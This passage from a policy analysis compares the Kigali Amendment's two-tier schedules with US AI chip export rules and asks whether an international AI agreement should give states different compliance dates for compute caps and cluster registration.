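Chip deliveries have lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to one company in each country. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including the surrounding equipment, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the Abu Dhabi plan. War has since made these projects riskier. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.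 Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

**India** has concentrated on widening access to compute. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The programme subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers and supports models in Indian languages. By late 2025 the government said it had more than 38,000 chips. That is slightly more than the 35,000 newer chips approved for a single company in the United Arab Emirates, which has less than a hundredth of India's population. Foreign companies are building on a larger scale. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion data centre project in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, which will add much more to the compute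 located in India than to the compute Indian companies own.

**Most other states** have very little compute. Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in its public cloud regions, and South Africa was the only African one. The World Bank found that high-income countries hosted 97 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts more than 140 data centres on the continent, including 64 in South Africa, but most of the 140 do ordinary computing. African companies and researchers have long relied on computing in Europe or the United States, and daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa make local data centres harder to run.

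Many governments now say they want "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines this as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough control over data, compute and models. This can range from owning everything to managing a dependence on foreign suppliers. For a country with no AI chips, a reliable contract to rent compute may be a more realistic form of sovereignty than a national cluster.

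### Kigali's Group 2 ten years later

Several of the ten Group 2 countries won later dates because their use of cooling was growing, but the ten have little in common in AI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are among the most ambitious builders outside the United States and China. Qatar joined them in December 2025, when the investment company Brookfield and a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture. India has a large AI programme and a very large potential market.

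Pakistan said in 2025 that it would set aside 2 gigawatts of electricity for AI data centres and bitcoin mining, but it has far less money for chips. Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are planning on a smaller scale. American sanctions prohibit sales of advanced chips to Iran, and Iraq has little AI infrastructure.

A list that sorted states by the AI compute they had in 2016 would now be badly out of date. Gulf governments could become major hosts within a few years because they had capital, energy and land, which would not have counted in a measure of AI compute.

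### The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025

The closest real case of country tiers for AI was an American export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. BIS published it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), it created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. Exceptions to the requirement divided countries into three groups.

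| | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18 countries, including Japan, the UK, Germany and Taiwan | Few limits for companies based there |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Pakistan, Poland, Israel and the six Gulf states | A cap for each country, with larger amounts for approved companies |
| Embargoed group | China, Russia, Iran, Iraq and other states under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licences normally refused |

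BIS took the embargoed group mainly from an existing export-control list. It chose the 18 allies by name, and every other country went into the middle group by default. The rule set no numerical test that a country could pass to move up.

The cap for a middle-group country was about 50,000 advanced chips in total through 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* notes that a country could double this cap by signing an agreement with the US government. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

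Companies that met strict security standards had separate and much larger allowances. A trusted company based in the United States or an allied country could place up to 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one middle-group country. A company with the equivalent of two million chips could therefore place 140,000 there, almost three times the country's own cap. Such a company could keep no more than a quarter of its compute outside the allied group, and an American company had to keep at least half at home. A company based in a middle-group country could apply for up to about 320,000 chips per country by the end of 2027.

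The rule therefore restricted a country's compute less than the figure of 50,000 suggests, but it steered growth towards trusted companies, especially American ones. A Gulf state could have hosted a very large data centre owned by Microsoft, but would have found it much harder to own one itself.

The cap also didn't depend on a country's size, so it allowed India one chip for every 28,000 people and Qatar one for about every 60. A Kigali limit scales with a country's past use, but the American cap was fixed, so no government could raise it by importing more chips beforehand.

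The framework also controlled exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed AI models. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) calls these the first export controls on AI models.

### Who objected, and why it was withdrawn

American technology companies had warned before publication that the rule would harm them. Nvidia called it misguided, and Microsoft later asked the new administration to remove the quotas for the middle group, arguing that customers there would turn to China. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market. Only ten of the 27 member states were among the allies, and those left out included Poland, a NATO member, which had the same status as Pakistan.

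Companies had 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. Just before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American partners (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

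President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the same week, and the Abu Dhabi campus was one result. Bilateral deals began to replace the tiers almost at once. A deal could bring a rich Gulf state with something to offer far more than 50,000 chips.

The main limits never took effect, so the episode cannot show whether the caps would have slowed anyone down. But friendly governments resented a lower rank even when the practical limits were negotiable.

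### The rules in force since November 2026

The administration took 18 months to replace the framework. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump officials. This was largely right about China, but not about the three country groups. On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally removed most of the framework, including the controls on model weights.

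The new rule restores licence requirements for countries on three older lists, which BIS drew up because of national security, missile proliferation and arms embargoes. The combined list in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) covers all of Kigali's ten Group 2 countries except India. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the stated grounds that buyers there might pass chips on. Malaysia is an understandable choice, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

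In those five countries, buyers with an American parent company are exempt from the licence requirement, though exporters must report the sales. An American company's data centre in Brazil can therefore get chips more easily than a Brazilian company's data centre there.

The rule restricts chips by where they are located, and also by where the companies renting their compute are based. A seller needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. Operators that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

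The system is less predictable than the one it replaced. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Congress may go further. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect more legislation in *No Red Flags*. They also report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls.

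### How the framework differed from Kigali

The United States wrote the Diffusion Framework without giving the countries in the lower groups a vote, and it could drop the framework in four months. Changing the Kigali groups takes a decision by the parties, so a government that has won the later dates can expect to keep them even when the US administration changes.

The framework also set no cap on compute in the United States, which wrote it. It restricted where American companies could put their chips, but the requirement to keep at least half at home would have increased domestic compute. Under Kigali, by contrast, the developed countries that demanded cuts from others started their own in 2019, five years before Group 1's freeze.

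The two systems also used tiers for opposite purposes. Kigali needed countries' consent, so it gave easier terms to those that might otherwise have stayed out. The framework gave easier terms to countries the United States already trusted and set the strictest limits on China, its main rival. That gave China little incentive to cooperate and encouraged it to build its own chips.

The United States could act alone because it controlled much of the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single manufacturer in Taiwan makes almost all of them. American law also covers chips made abroad with American technology, and the November rule keeps that power. No country had comparable control over HFCs in 2016. American control over chips could weaken if Huawei or another Chinese company catches up, and smuggling already reduces its effect.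 Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is 13 times the basic cap that the framework would have set for a middle-group country.

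## Should an AI agreement put states on different schedules?

Hardly any AI treaty drafts set different dates for different countries. Most sort training runs or AI systems by size and apply the same limits in every state that joins.

### What existing proposals sort

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, all parties accept the same ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The rules depend on the size of training runs and chip clusters, and states are treated differently mostly according to their power and whether they have joined. The United States and China start as the only members of the Executive Council, each with a veto, and parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. The main text gives every party 120 days to register all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest registering the largest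 clusters first: those of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, 1,000 by day 10, 100 by day 100 and 16 in the second year.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems by training compute. A model above a set threshold would need outside audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause its development. The paper's review of earlier proposals lists thresholds from 10²¹ operations, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10²⁵, a 10,000-fold range. These thresholds apply to models, wherever a developer trains them.

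Finke divides the agreement into phases. All signatories would share one compute cap and raise it together in steps, once they agreed that AI development had become safer. The first phase would last five years, and the parties could extend it by two. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only a single international laboratory be allowed to train models above 10²⁴ operations, and that all signatories share the benefits.

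The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a project led jointly by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, makes the clearest call for sorting states. It recommends that a country's responsibilities depend on its "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". It states this as a principle, and it draws lessons from agreements on climate, trade, nuclear safety, health and transport, but not ozone. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considers a looser model, the Paris climate agreement, in which each country chooses its own target. That model would suit AI badly if one careless country could endanger all the others.

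The ozone treaties appear in these proposals mainly as background. Scher and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that led the US Congress to restrict domestic industry. Finke examines how states can leave the Protocol, and warns that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear while AI progress is fast and exponential. Finke would therefore impose limits from the start, unlike the Vienna Convention. No published proposal appears to apply Kigali's two groups to AI, so the analysis below is new and is based on the Kigali record and these drafts.

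### The case for later dates

Later compliance dates could bring in countries that would otherwise stay out. The World Internet Conference cites a United Nations count of participation in seven recent AI governance initiatives. Only 7 of the 193 UN member states took part in all seven, and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

It could matter a great deal if some states stayed out of an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together and nobody else did, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Easier terms probably helped bring India into the Kigali Amendment, although a third of the countries that received them still have not joined.

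Fairness is a second reason. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) describes a line of thought in international law that ties a state's duties to its capabilities, with the Kyoto Protocol as a major example. South Centre complains in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that AI governance has so far marginalised many developing countries' priorities. Because so much of the world's AI compute is in the United States, most governments can reasonably say they did not create the risk.

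The climate argument applies only partly to AI, though. Past emissions are still warming the planet, whereas past AI training has mostly given an advantage to those who did it. A uniform cap would preserve that advantage. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their draft agreement would let people keep using those models but restrict major changes to them. An Indian or Emirati company that had not trained such a model before the cap took effect could not do so afterwards.

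A later date would let that company catch up, but it would add to the models the agreement is meant to prevent. Access to existing models would address much of the same complaint at less risk, and anyone can already download many of them. Access would not satisfy a government that wants its own model.

Some governments also need time to build a regulator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no South African rules specific to the risks of general-purpose AI, and South Africa never adopted its draft AI policy. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding treaty on AI, but the convention gave them no duties specific to general-purpose models.

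The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each party to update its register of chip clusters every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of a council decision. This would be substantial work for South Africa, which has far more data centres than most African countries. Many governments had a similar problem in 2016, when they could not say how much HFC they used. A new regulator needs extra time to set up registers and inspections, but much less time to ban the largest training runs, particularly in a country where nobody is planning one.

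Finally, a late date might do little harm if the country that gets it has very few chips, but this depends on the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of various sizes would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. The table extends their figures to two higher thresholds: 10²⁵, which the EU's AI Act uses for models with systemic risk, and 10²⁶, at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports.

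| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 35,000 | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |

At Scher and colleagues' 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. A medium-sized company in almost any country could afford that many and use them to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations within two weeks. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁶ within a few months would take a cluster of many thousands of chips, which few countries have. Late compliance dates for small states are therefore dangerous if the cap is low, though fairly harmless if it is high. If algorithms improve and the parties lower the cap to compensate, more states will be able to exceed it.

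### Where developers would train

Developers could respond to an early limit by training somewhere else. Kigali largely avoids this problem because it limits consumption as well as production. If a refrigerant maker moves from China to India, the gas it sells back to China still counts towards China's consumption. But an AI company that trained a model in India could escape the early tier's training cap and still sell access to the model over the internet in China, Europe or America.

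Moving would not take long. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. American companies already run many of the data centres outside the United States, so some would not need to build new ones. A four-year gap between tiers, like the one between the Kigali freeze dates, would leave time for several generations of models.

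The parties could prevent this by applying the same limit to the largest training runs in every state. A company would then gain nothing by moving. But a government that wants to host or train frontier AI would lose the part of the later schedule it cares about most.

Trade controls are another possible answer, but they have a similar drawback. Scher and colleagues would let parties sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, so a late-tier party could import many chips before its cap began. The early tier could restrict those sales, but the late tier would then offer a country more time and fewer chips. The American Diffusion Framework offered its middle group roughly the same terms, and friendly governments resented them.

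Limits could also apply by company, so that an American or Chinese developer would be under its home country's cap wherever it trained. The US chip rule of November 2026 is similar in that it depends on where a data centre's customers are based. This would stop Google or Alibaba from moving a training run to Abu Dhabi, but a new Emirati company could still hire their researchers. Early-tier governments could ban services that use models trained above the cap, but they would struggle to stop people downloading those models once they were released. A shared limit closes these gaps more reliably than any control on trade or companies.

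### When one system is enough

The harm from HFCs grows with total emissions. The later dates for Group 2 probably reduce the amendment's projected benefit by only a few per cent, a loss the other parties could accept in return for India's participation. The most serious AI risks may not depend on a total in this way. If one uncontrollable system could cause a global catastrophe, it would matter little whether the country that built it had 1 per cent of the world's compute or 50 per cent.

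Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten late-tier states had a 1 per cent chance per year of producing such a system. Over a four-year delay, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 33 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for a single late-tier state. The number of states in the late tier therefore matters even when each looks harmless on its own.

The World Internet Conference recognises this problem, warning that a regulatory gap in any one country could become a global risk. It calls this the "barrel effect", after the idea that a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. It also recommends that responsibilities vary with a country's capacity, which is compatible with the warning only if the rules that prevent the worst outcomes are the same for every country.

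Supporters of tiers could reply that without them, a country may stay outside the agreement. A late-tier party that reports its chips and admits inspectors is safer than a non-party that does neither. This argument was persuasive for HFCs, because a refusal by India or Saudi Arabia would have left that country's emissions uncontrolled.

Whether an AI agreement should put states on different schedules depends on what happens to countries that refuse to join. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, outsiders cannot normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and the parties may use sanctions or, as a last resort, force against a state that develops superintelligence. A late-tier party with plenty of chips and no cap could therefore be more dangerous than an outsider with hardly any. Smuggling could change this comparison, since even a thousand chips would be enough to exceed a cap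 of 10²⁴ operations.

Membership could also help a country prepare to leave. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw, so they would require the Executive Council to approve sales of chip-making equipment even between parties. Putting such a state in a later tier would give it several years to build training capacity legally.

Many other AI harms are cumulative. Each fraud or cyberattack that a late-tier country fails to prevent does its own damage, so the harm from delaying rules against them is roughly proportional to the country's use of AI. A later date for those rules is much easier to defend than a later date for a limit on frontier AI.

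### Who would get the later dates

Kigali's negotiators made Group 2's possible compliance deferral conditional on growth. That would be a poor test for AI because it would favour ambitious states, whose delay would matter most. The UAE could point to its huge planned campus in Abu Dhabi, while Kenya, which had no AI chips in its public cloud regions, could show no comparable growth. It made sense to let HFC use rise for a while so that families could buy their first air conditioners, but growth in training compute is what an AI agreement would be trying to control.

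Negotiators could instead assign schedules by a measure of need, such as income or people's access to AI services. This would help Kenya and India and give the UAE nothing. It would be fairer, but tiers are also meant to persuade states to join, and the UAE's participation matters more than Kenya's. A single test is unlikely to favor both poor states and states that could undermine the agreement.

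Naming the states in each group avoids the need for a test, but it rewards holding out, as Kigali's list did. A government that knew this history would enter AI talks asking for a very late date. Finke points out that a different design carries a related danger. If the restrictions could end only after a certain state had joined a global AI project, that state would have considerable influence over how long they lasted.

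Holding out for a later date would hurt some countries more in an AI agreement than it did in the Kigali negotiations. India, the UAE and Kenya depend on imported AI chips, so an agreement that cut off chip supplies to outsiders would give them a strong reason to sign quickly. China could wait more easily because it makes some of its own chips, and Scher and colleagues would also give it a veto. China is therefore the country best able to win a late date, and one of the two whose late date would do the most damage. The parties could reduce the reward for delay by starting benefits, such as funding or access to computing, only when a country accepts its limits, which the Kigali deal did not do.

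Fixed dates in an AI agreement would also become outdated quickly. Kigali's schedules run until 2047, whereas an AI concession comparable to Group 2's later baseline would last only three to five months. Most drafters of AI agreements expect frequent revisions. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review their compute threshold at least once a year, and other researchers want revisions every couple of months. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. By comparison, an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol normally becomes binding six months after formal notice.

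Faster revision would keep the limits up to date, but it would make a later start date less valuable. A government that signed because its cap would not start for four years would feel cheated if an official could bring the cap forward at short notice. The parties could promise fixed dates for duties such as setting up a regulator, where an outdated schedule does little harm, and keep the training cap open to change.

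### Four designs and five states

An agreement could put all states on one schedule, or give named groups of states different schedules, as the Kigali Amendment does. It could also group states by their measured compute and move them between groups automatically as their compute changed. A fourth design would set common limits on frontier AI and let some states start their lesser duties later. The table shows how each design might treat five countries.

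| | One schedule | Named groups | Groups by measured compute | Common frontier limits, later dates for lesser duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Accepts the cap at once | Early group | Top group | All duties at once |
| **China** | Accepts the cap at once | Early group, unless it holds out | Top group | All duties at once |
| **India** | Gives up training frontier models | Probably gets late dates | Middle group at first | Same cap, more time to register small clusters |
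| **UAE** | Can host large data centres but not the largest training runs | Gets late dates if it bargains well | Moves up as its new campus opens | Same cap, registers its large clusters at once |
| **Kenya** | Needs a regulator for very little compute | Late group, with little to gain from it | Bottom group | Same cap, more time and money for a regulator |

A single schedule deals best with relocation and with the danger from a single system, and it needs no list or test to sort states into groups. Several parts of the Montreal Protocol would carry over, including the ban on trade with non-parties, the voting rule for adjustments and a fund for poorer countries. Kenya would need the fund most, because without it Kenya would pay for a regulator and receive little in return, since it has hardly any frontier AI to restrict.

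An AI agreement that named the states in each group could copy almost all of the Kigali model. The parties could list the states in a separate decision, as Kigali's parties did for Group 2, so that the list would be easy to change. But Kigali's groups appear to have stayed the same for ten years, and a list of AI states could become outdated much sooner, as the UAE's rise shows. It would help if the later deadlines lapsed unless the parties voted to renew them.

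An AI agreement with named groups should not follow Kigali in basing each country's baseline on its own recent use, because that would tempt states to stockpile chips.

Article 5's original limit on consumption per head is a closer precedent for groups based on measured compute than Kigali's two groups are. Reassigning countries automatically would spare the parties a vote each time one outgrew its group. It would also reverse the incentive in Kigali's baselines, which give governments a reason to buy too much. Because a country with more compute would face stricter duties, its government would be tempted to report too little.

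That makes measurement critical, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals it reviews depend on mechanisms, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance. Inspectors could use ownership records in the meantime, but they would still have to decide which country a data centre counts towards when its site, operator and customers are in different countries.

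The choice of unit would change the groups too. India's public programme has about as many chips as the United States approved for one Emirati company, so on those figures total compute would put the two countries in the same group. Per head, the UAE would have about a hundred times as much as India. A count per head is fairer to India, but a dangerous training run needs a certain total number of chips, regardless of a country's population. Reassignment would also have to be quick. If a company can build a frontier data centre in four months, an annual count could register it eight months after completion, so the trigger for reassignment should probably be a large chip order or the start of construction.

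The evidence best supports common limits on frontier AI, with later deadlines for some countries on lesser duties. Every party would accept the training cap and register its largest clusters from the start. Countries with little capacity would get more time to set up auditors, collect incident reports and find small clusters.

Kigali is a good precedent for applying some obligations without a delay for the slower group. Group 2 got no extra time to deal with HFC-23, a potent by-product, or to start licensing imports and exports. In an AI agreement, the frontier training cap would correspond to the HFC-23 obligation, and registering large clusters would correspond to licensing.

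The emissions that governments report under the HFC-23 rule do not match atmospheric measurements. A common limit on AI training would therefore need outside checks from the first day, especially in countries still building their own regulators.

The size-based timetable in the draft by Scher and colleagues would largely stagger states' obligations without naming countries. The UAE would have to register a large cluster on the first day, while Kenya would probably have nothing to register until much later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging gives states more opportunity to hide chips. The risk is smaller if the largest clusters come first, because they are the hardest to hide. A list of countries would still be useful for deciding who gets money and extra time to set up a regulator. The World Internet Conference suggests dedicated AI development funds, and bonds that offer debt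 relief to countries that meet agreed targets.

This design has the least to offer an ambitious state such as India or the UAE, since it denies them extra time for frontier training. They might instead accept guaranteed access to chips and to permitted models, or a seat on the agreement's council, which Scher and colleagues would allow to expand. A higher common cap would also make it easier for both countries to sign. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so an Indian or Emirati company could still train a model of that size under a cap of 10²⁵, but not under a cap of 10²⁴. However, a higher cap would allow larger and possibly more dangerous models in every country.
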